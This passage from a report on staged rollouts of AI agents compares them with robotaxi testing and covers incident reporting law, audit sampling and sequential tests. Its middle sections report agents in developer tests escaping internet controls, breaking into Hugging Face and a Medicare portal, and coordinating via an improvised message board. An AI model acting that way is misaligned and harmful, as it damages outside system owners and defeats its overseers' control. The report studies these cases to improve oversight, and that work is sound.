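| Reversibility | The company can stop the cars but can't undo an injury | The company can withdraw permissions and restore files, but can't take back leaked data |

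Agents accumulate exposure much faster than cars. If 500 employees each give an agent 20 tasks a day for 60 days, they produce 600,000 tasks, while the 30 robotaxi employees in the earlier example take 3,600 rides in the same time. If a particular kind of failure never occurs in the 600,000 tasks, the 3/*n* rule puts its rate below 1 in 200,000. But an agent's tasks, such as writing code and making payments, usually differ more than miles driven in the same city. If only 1 task in 1,000 involves a payment, the record contains 600 payments, and even if none went wrong, the rule only puts the rate of wrong payments below 1 in 200.

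Even a good agent record is hard to judge without a human benchmark. Robotaxi developers disagree about which human drivers to compare against, but they do have crash statistics. No agency counts how often human clerks refund the wrong customer, so a retailer would have to audit its own past refunds. For some agent failures, the human rate is close to zero. An office worker who can't find a government statistic doesn't normally break into the department's server to get it, so a standard of "no worse than a person" would allow almost no failures of this kind.

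### Whether staff can stand in for customers

Employees differ from customers in skill, which affects how often an agent succeeds, whereas a passenger's knowledge of cars doesn't affect how well a robotaxi drives. Novices' Claude Code sessions succeeded only about half as often as those of more knowledgeable users. If a developer's staff are all knowledgeable and half its customers are novices, the success rate falls by about a quarter at public release, even though the agent hasn't changed.

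Staff may also have a different version of the product, as they did when Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce the Claude Code bug. This can make internal use look worse than customer use. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models in those tests ran without safeguards that customers' versions have and that would have blocked the behaviour. If that is right, the failures overstate the danger of the released product. Tests without failures would have been good evidence for the customer version on the same tasks, because adding a safeguard rarely makes an agent more likely to break into something.

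The access that staff give an agent can make its record look better or worse than it would with customers. An engineer may connect it to the company's code, internal network and cloud accounts, which is a harsher test than most customers would set up. OpenAI's long-running model got into colleagues' machines partly because they were on the same network. But the engineer's agent doesn't have to work with a retailer's old payment system or handle complaints from strangers, a few of whom are trying to steal. An agent that does well with broad access to a company's tidy systems can therefore still fail in a customer's messy one, even with narrower access.

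Employees who ride in robotaxis are unrepresentative too, since they may ride at unusual hours in a few neighbourhoods. The developer can correct much of that by sending cars to other streets at other times, with or without a passenger. Correcting the bias in an agent's record takes other people's tasks, data and permissions, which the developer mostly can't obtain without letting those people use the agent. Employee use of an agent is therefore better for finding faults than for estimating how often customers will encounter them.

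### Who else is exposed

Robotaxi rides limited to employees still expose cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers to risk. An agent used only by employees similarly exposes the owners of any system it can reach. Those owners may be anywhere in the world, and they have no visible warning like an approaching car.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, came from a test of AI agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release, which ran with fewer safeguards than customers' systems. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, about 1,200 agents found a message board that the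 agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

That disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither it nor its testing partner knew this was false. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

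The Australian case took longest to come out. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation when it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the agent accessed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, and that three other government systems might also have been affected.

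OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents released in parliament showing that nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours and that the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

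All of these agents were taking part in the developers' own tests, so the cases provide little evidence about what happens when an employee asks an agent for help with ordinary work. They are comparable to the robotaxi testing that comes before anyone rides. But they do show that a system can reach people outside the company even when only the company can use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

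An agent can also run at a very large scale while its use is still internal. With robotaxis, fewer riders usually mean fewer cars and miles, and so less danger to pedestrians. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Such runs don't need an employee waiting for the result, so limiting the number of users doesn't limit the number of runs.

Anthropic's six cases amount to about one in 23,500 of the runs it searched. A developer that closely watched only the first 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Four of the six came from the same test scenario, so a developer that didn't use that scenario would have had an even smaller chance.

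Mistakes about an agent's boundary are also harder to notice. A robotaxi that strays outside its approved district at 25 miles an hour is about four miles away after ten minutes, on a road where people can see it. In one run, an Anthropic model examined roughly 9,000 outside targets before getting into one company's application.

### Crash reports and AI incident reports

Developers must report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA whether they happen during tests or in public service. The regulator's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers prototypes on public roads, and its criteria don't depend on who is in the car. The company has five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing. It reports crashes with lesser damage monthly. The reporting duty applies if the automated system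 was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a developer can't avoid a report by handing control to a person just before impact.

The five days start when the company receives notice, which includes a news story or a customer's complaint, whether or not the company has verified it. OpenAI said it spent the month between finding the Medicare breach and reporting it validating and investigating the facts. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. If a five-day rule like NHTSA's had applied from that date, the report would have been 24 days late. That delay could cost a carmaker up to about $669,000 at NHTSA's maximum penalty of $27,874 a day.

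California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Pho reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI concluded that state laws arguably didn't oblige OpenAI to disclose the incident, and would have required very little information even if they had applied.

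SB 53 does cover internal use in another way, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A robotaxi rule with a similar threshold would cover almost no crashes.

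The public also sees much less about agents than about robotaxis. NHTSA publishes its crash reports, and companies can ask it to withhold only the software version, whether the car was inside its approved domain, and the written account of what happened, though these are three of the most useful facts for judging a staged rollout. California exempts both its incident reports and the internal-use summaries from its public-records law, according to the bill text from the California Legislature.

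NHTSA's order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without touching anything. NHTSA also says on its crash-data page that companies sometimes confused fully automated systems with driver assistance in their reports. Still, the order fixed a weakness that AI reporting has now. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the older early-warning rules required a report only when somebody had already made a claim or alleged a defect. If AI developers had to report only after a complaint, the Medicare breach would have gone unreported, because the government didn't know about it.

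For AI agents, the threshold for reporting an incident matters more than the deadline, because a 72-hour deadline has no effect on an incident that nobody has to report. Lawmakers have still paid a lot of attention to deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the European Union's code of practice vary the deadline with severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. NHTSA extended its deadline from one day to five. Its follow-up often didn't start for several days anyway, and companies usually contacted the agency directly after a noteworthy crash. The shorter deadline had mostly kept staff on call at weekends.

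Some proposals would change the threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face case would clearly fit that description. The Medicare portal case might not, if a court decided that aggregate statistics and file names weren't confidential enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, notes that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical incident require no harm.

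In *Trust but Verify*, a report on SB 53's first year, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They would leave much of the design of safety practices to the companies, which makes reliable incident reports more important because the state needs them to check whether those practices work.

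### Logs, replays and permissions

Agents are easier to test than robotaxis in some ways. A developer can record every command an agent issues, rerun the same task thousands of times, and withdraw a permission in seconds. Much of an agent's work takes place inside computers, so a test copy of a task can be nearly exact, unlike a simulated street.

Logs made the July discoveries possible. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. At ten minutes per run, a person would need about 23,500 hours to read the same records, so software presumably did most of the searching. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its logs, although the portal's owners hadn't noticed it. Road-safety investigators would benefit from complete records of every trip, including those that seemed to go well.

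But a log helps only if somebody looks for the right thing in it. Nobody searched the logs until about three months after Anthropic's earliest case. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

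An agent developer can easily repeat a trial many times, but doing so may endanger outsiders. Anthropic would need about 70,500 runs, which it could do in parallel, to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-23,500 failure again. If the boundary still had the same hole, those runs would break into outside systems three times on average. A robotaxi company can repeatedly throw a dummy in front of its car on a closed track without endangering anybody. An agent developer can test as safely only if its test environment is closed, and in these cases the developers wrongly believed it was.

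Developers can stop an agent quickly. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. But a company can withdraw only the permissions it knows about, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were using access nobody had meant to give them. After the 5 July incident, OpenAI closed the route it knew of, removed exposed credentials and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. During the attack that followed, some of them copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, which stopping the agents couldn't undo.

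## What would a rollout need in order to justify wider scope?

A rollout can justify wider scope if the company decides beforehand what the rollout has to show, lets the agent do what the wider scope would allow, and checks the results without relying on complaints or the agent's own reports. For a refund agent, that might take two months and about 4,000 checked payments. The result would support only a modest claim about fairly common mistakes, so the company would have to control rare ones in other ways.

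### A claim that the rollout could contradict

A rollout needs to test a claim specific enough for the results to disprove. "The agent is ready to pay refunds" is too vague, because no particular result would show that it's false. Suppose a shop wants its agent to pay refunds of up to £50 without an employee's approval. It could claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these payments will go to the wrong person or be for the wrong amount. This claim can be tested because it specifies a permission, a failure and a rate. The rate should reflect how many errors the shop can tolerate. If the agent pays 150 refunds a day, 1 in 1,000 is about one wrong payment a week, costing £50 at most.

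A guide to pilot contracts on Mondaq also recommends writing down which data, tools and credentials the agent may use, and which actions it may recommend, start or complete. The contract should separate problems the developer may fix and retest from events that pause or end the pilot. For the shop, the developer might be allowed to fix and retest after a refund that is £3 too large, while an attempt to get round the £50 limit might pause or end the pilot.

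The shop then counts only the payments that the agent made unaided, because only those could have gone wrong in the way the claim describes. It also needs separate counts for unusual cases. Suppose 2% of refunds go to customers who have changed their bank card since they ordered, and the agent pays three of these a day, or 60 in 20 days. Even if all 60 are right, up to 5% of such refunds could be going wrong, by the 3/*n* rule.

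During the count, the shop has to keep the model, instructions, tools and memory unchanged. Lonkar recommends recording identifiers for the old and new versions, the start and end times, the number of tasks, every alert and the reason for any rollback. This record lets the shop prove later which agent made the 3,000 payments.

Finally, the shop draws customers at random instead of using staff or volunteers. It should draw customers rather than individual complaints, since one customer's complaints tend to be similar. It can also add customers with unusual accounts if it reports their results separately.

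### Auditing the payments and testing the auditors

The shop should pick payments at random from all those the agent made. An auditor then compares each one with the order and the customer's original message, and ignores the agent's summary.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many payments the auditors check, and hardly at all on their share of the total. The shop needs about 3,000 correct payments to support its claim, so at 150 payments a day it has to check every one for 20 days. A retailer that pays 10,000 refunds a day could also finish in 20 days by checking 150 a day. But if its agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, it will have made about 200 wrong refunds by then.

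Auditors need clear rules for what counts as wrong. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, explain that an agent's behavior is especially hard to judge because the same request can have several acceptable answers. They add that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the replies it got. For example, an auditor who looks only at the payment would pass an agent that paid the right customer the right amount but read three other customers' files first.

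Auditors also miss things, and the shop can plant known faults to measure how often. Staff write up 100 false records, such as a payment to a customer with a similar name or a second refund on the same order, without moving any money. They mix these into the audit queue without telling the auditors. If the auditors find 90 of the 100, the shop can be 95% confident that they catch at least about 84% of such faults. It then needs 3,000/0.84, or about 3,570, audited payments instead of 3,000. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so the combined confidence is only about 90%. If the auditors find only 50, the number of audited payments needed rises to at least 6,000. The planted faults have to be as subtle as real ones, or the shop will overestimate its auditors. The guide on Mondaq suggests that measuring human reviewers' catch rates may matter as much as measuring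 the agent's errors.

The shop can also plant faults earlier in the process, for example by making a test copy of the payment system time out or return the wrong customer. This shows whether the agent pays twice and whether any alarm goes off. According to Huo and colleagues, current agent frameworks rarely let testers inject faults like these, so the shop may have to build its own tools for doing so.

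Some mistakes will get past even good auditors. A customer may write a month later to say that she never asked for a refund, or a bank may report that the card was stolen. The shop therefore needs a soak period longer than the task and the usual reporting delay combined. The agent can keep paying small refunds during this time, since the shop is only delaying the next increase in scope.

### Why daily looks need a sequential test

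The shop will check its audit results every day, and repeated checks can mislead it as they can in a canary comparison. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that the usual significance calculations assume nobody monitors the test continuously.

To show with 95% confidence that the refund agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 audited payments with no error, or about 4,740 with one. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass either test alone 5% of the time. But suppose the shop plans for 3,000 payments, finds one error and continues to 4,740. That agent then has two chances to pass, and its total probability of passing is 7.6%. If the shop would also accept two errors in 6,300, the probability is 9.4%. It keeps rising for as long as the shop is willing to extend the test.

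In a sequential test, the analyst plans several looks at the data and keeps the total chance of a wrong verdict within a limit. The shop could decide in advance to pass the agent after 3,400 payments with no error, or after 5,320 with one. An agent that errs once in 1,000 payments has a 3.3% chance of passing at the first look and a 1.7% chance of passing at the second, for a total of 5%. Allowing the second look means the first needs 400 more payments than a test with only one look.

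Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that Netflix developers wanted to catch faults early, so they kept rerunning tests designed to be run once. This produced so many false alarms that developers could lose trust in the canary. The researchers replaced these tests with one that draws a band of uncertainty around each version's results. The band is wide enough to be valid at every sample size at once, so developers can check the results after every observation.

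By their formulas, a 95% confidence band from 3,000 observations extends about 2.5 percentage points to each side if the data are checked once and about 5 if they are checked continuously. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so continuous checking needs about four times as much data to reach the same precision.

This drawback hardly matters for large faults at a large company. In one Netflix canary, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that films were starting more slowly. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device. Lindon and colleagues say Netflix's earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or longer. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents a test with the same purpose for counts of events, such as errors and successful sign-ins.

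The Netflix method has two other features that the shop could copy. First, it compares the whole spread of results instead of only the average. The average refund could stay at £25 while a few customers got far too much, and a comparison of averages would miss that. Second, it has a rule for ending a canary that looks fine. The developer chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and the test stops once the band lies within that tolerance. Without such a rule, a canary with no fault could run indefinitely.

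The shop can copy everything except the speed, because 150 refunds a day are too few to show a small difference within minutes. For serious events it needs fixed limits, such as stopping at the first payment above £50. Lonkar says a canary must have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop it. The shop should name the person on duty who can switch off the agent's payments without approval from the project's manager.

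### The refund agent's rollout

The table combines these steps. It assumes that the auditors catch at least 84% of wrong payments, which raises the number of audited payments needed from 3,400 to about 4,050 and from 5,320 to about 6,330.

| When | What the shop does | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first day | Freezes the version, measures the auditors' catch rate, tries the limits and the off switch on a copy of the payment system | A limit or switch that doesn't work |
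| Days 1 to 27 | Lets the agent pay 150 refunds a day of up to £50 and audits them all | A second wrong payment, or any payment above a limit |
| Days 28 to 43, only if the auditors have found one wrong payment | Continues in the same way | The same events |
| The next 30 days | Keeps the agent's scope unchanged and waits for disputes | Disputes that bring the known wrong payments to two |

The rollout takes 57 days if the auditors find no errors and 73 if they find one. If customers take 30 days on average to report a mistake, as in the earlier example, about three quarters of the reportable mistakes from a 27-day stage will have surfaced by the end of the 30-day wait. Reaching 95% would take a wait of about 77 days.

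An agent passes the audit reliably only if its error rate is well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. One that makes one wrong payment in 10,000 would pass about 91% of the time, but one that makes one in 2,000, half the limit, would pass only about 30% of the time. So if the agent fails, the shop can't yet rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000, but it shouldn't conclude that the rate is that high.

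Passing would justify letting the same version pay refunds of up to £50 to more customers without approval, but not raising the limit to £500. If only three refunds a day are above £50, the shop would need more than three years to collect 3,400 of them. It makes more sense for employees to keep approving the large ones, since three a day is very little work.

No rollout at this shop can test for failures as rare as one in 100,000 payments, because ruling out a higher rate would take about 300,000 payments without an error, or 2,000 days. The shop has to limit the damage instead, with caps that the payment software enforces whatever the agent requests. It could allow one refund per order, £100 per customer per month and £5,000 a day in total. If the average refund is £25, refunds on a normal day total £3,750, so the daily cap would rarely block a legitimate one. Even if a thief found a message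 that made the agent pay every time, the shop would lose at most £5,000 that day.

That protection doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely the failure is, but it covers only money. A cap on refunds does nothing if the agent sends one customer's address to another, so the shop also has to limit which records the agent can read. Before the first day, the shop should pay testers to attack the agent on the copy, and it should time how long the off switch takes to work.

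### Two proposals from November 2026

Lonkar sets out a procedure for agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. The company first freezes a proposed change as a *candidate*. The change becomes *audit-passed* if it improves on the current version by a worthwhile margin on at least one chosen measure, doesn't fall too far behind on the others, and meets fixed rules such as which tools it may use. It then runs as a *canary* with limited traffic, permissions or running time, and becomes *committed* only after meeting criteria the company set beforehand.

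The main addition to ordinary practice is a check on the evaluator. If a language model scores the agent's work, a change that makes the agent sound more confident may raise its scores without improving its work. For every candidate, Lonkar's procedure compares the evaluator's scores with those from a more trustworthy source, such as human judges, and subtracts the likely overestimate.

Lonkar tested this in a simulation of 3,000 update campaigns for each setting, with ten candidates in each campaign, about half of them harmful. The harmful ones were 10 points worse than the current version, but in one setting the evaluator scored every candidate 25 points too high, so they looked 15 points better. In that setting, the procedure accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns without the correction and in none with it. But when Lonkar deliberately used unrepresentative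 data to measure how much the evaluator overscored, the corrected procedure accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns.

This shows only that the statistics work as intended under the simulation's assumptions. The procedure needs a lot of data. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it accepted between 53% and 76% of the good updates, depending on the evaluator's optimism. By Lonkar's planning formula, reliably detecting a 10-point margin on one measure would take 84,564 observations for the first candidate, including 67,651 to check the evaluator. At five minutes each, those checks would take a person about 5,600 hours. The hundredth candidate would need 231,929 observations, because each new candidate gets a smaller share of the total allowance for error.

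*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) makes the other proposal, for prediction models whose accuracy falls as the world changes. When a detector signals a change, the system retrains the model only if enough cases have known answers and accuracy has really dropped. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model gets 20% of cases until 300 of them have known answers, then all cases until another 600 do. If it does clearly worse than the old model at either point, the system rolls it back.

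Sadeghian and colleagues compared this policy with six others on 13 streams of data, such as weather and flight records. They had predicted that their policy would never be meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but it sometimes was. When a retraining was weighted no more heavily than one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. The canary had rejected many new models that would have done better than the old ones. On four streams the full policy beat three simple alternatives at once, but only when a retraining was weighted as heavily as dozens or hundreds of wrong predictions.

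This is good evidence that a cautious canary can do more harm than good when mistakes are minor and the old version is getting worse. But the experiments count every wrong prediction as equally bad, and none of them involved an agent. A payment to a thief can be far more harmful than a wrong flight forecast, which is a reason for more caution. The researchers also admit that their interim checks make false rollbacks more common, and they say a sequential test would fix this.

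Their system handles rollbacks in a way the shop could copy. After a rollback caused by bad incoming data, it stops retraining until the data are clean. After a rollback caused by a weak model, it waits for a shorter fixed time and can resume early in an emergency. If the shop's order database began returning the wrong names, it would make sense to suspend the agent's payments until someone had repaired the database, because going back to the previous agent would not correct the names.

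### Companies that rely on automated evaluation alone

Many companies ask for much less evidence than this. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed its readers and panel members in July and August 2026 about agents that deploy code or system changes to live services. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents either allowed some changes on the results of automated evaluation alone or were building towards this within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

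About 118 of the 140 respondents to the August survey worked at companies with autonomous agents, so chance alone gives the 56% a margin of about nine points either way. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of the August respondents, compared with 44% before, but the figure fell among them too, from 88% to 61%. The drop is therefore probably too large to be chance. However, the two surveys reached different people, who had all chosen to take part, and Plumb notes that the results don't necessarily describe companies in general. Machine Learning Times' *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), a repost of VentureBeat's July article, gives a figure of two-thirds for 157 companies, which may be lower than 75% because it includes companies without autonomous agents.

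In August, 61% of respondents at companies that test before deployment said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed internal testing and then failed a customer within the past year. That figure is the share reporting at least one failure, not the share of releases that failed. If each company had released 20 changes, each with a 5% chance of failing a customer, 64% of companies would have had at least one failure. The survey does show that passing an internal evaluation often isn't enough. According to the July article, only one company in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation.

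### Cost, speed and difficult cases

This design requires about 340 hours of auditing, at five minutes for each of 4,050 refunds. If employees previously spent five hours a day approving refunds, at two minutes each, the shop saves that much time after 68 days without approvals. The audit is reasonable for an agent that will pay refunds for a year, but not for one that sorts complaints into folders. A shop can also choose a weaker claim, since showing that an agent misfiles fewer than 1 in 100 complaints takes about 300 checks.

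The design could also slow down repairs, because each one restarts the count. Under a strict rule, customers would keep the faulty version for another two months. The shop can instead install the repair at once and have employees approve refunds again, so that only the agent's permission to pay unaided has to wait for the new count.

New models may arrive before the sample is complete. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a 57-day rollout that began on the first day would have left the shop 18 days to benefit before the next model came out. A company can keep the older model for as long as the supplier offers it. It can also run the new model in shadow mode on the same complaints and audit only the cases in which the two disagree, because the evidence about the old model's decisions applies to the new one when both make the same decision. If they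 agree on 98% of 4,050 refunds, the auditors have 81 to check.

Lonkar would require every new baseline to pass a comparison with the previous one, but he shows that the small losses this permits still add up. If the shop accepts a model up to one percentage point less accurate at each of five replacements, it may end up with an agent five points less accurate than the one it first approved. It should therefore also test every later model on a fixed set of cases from the first rollout.

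A shortage of difficult cases is the hardest of these problems to solve, because a longer rollout may not supply them. The 27 days of audits might all fall in a quiet month with no postal strike, product recall or organized fraud. Sadeghian and colleagues found that a more precise canary didn't always lead to better decisions, and warn that a few hundred cases may not represent the next 10,000. The shop can replay complaints from last December, invent cases that combine two problems, and test them all on the copy. But Huo and colleagues report no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough, so the shop has to rely on its own list of difficult cases. It should restore employee approval when something happens that the list doesn't cover.
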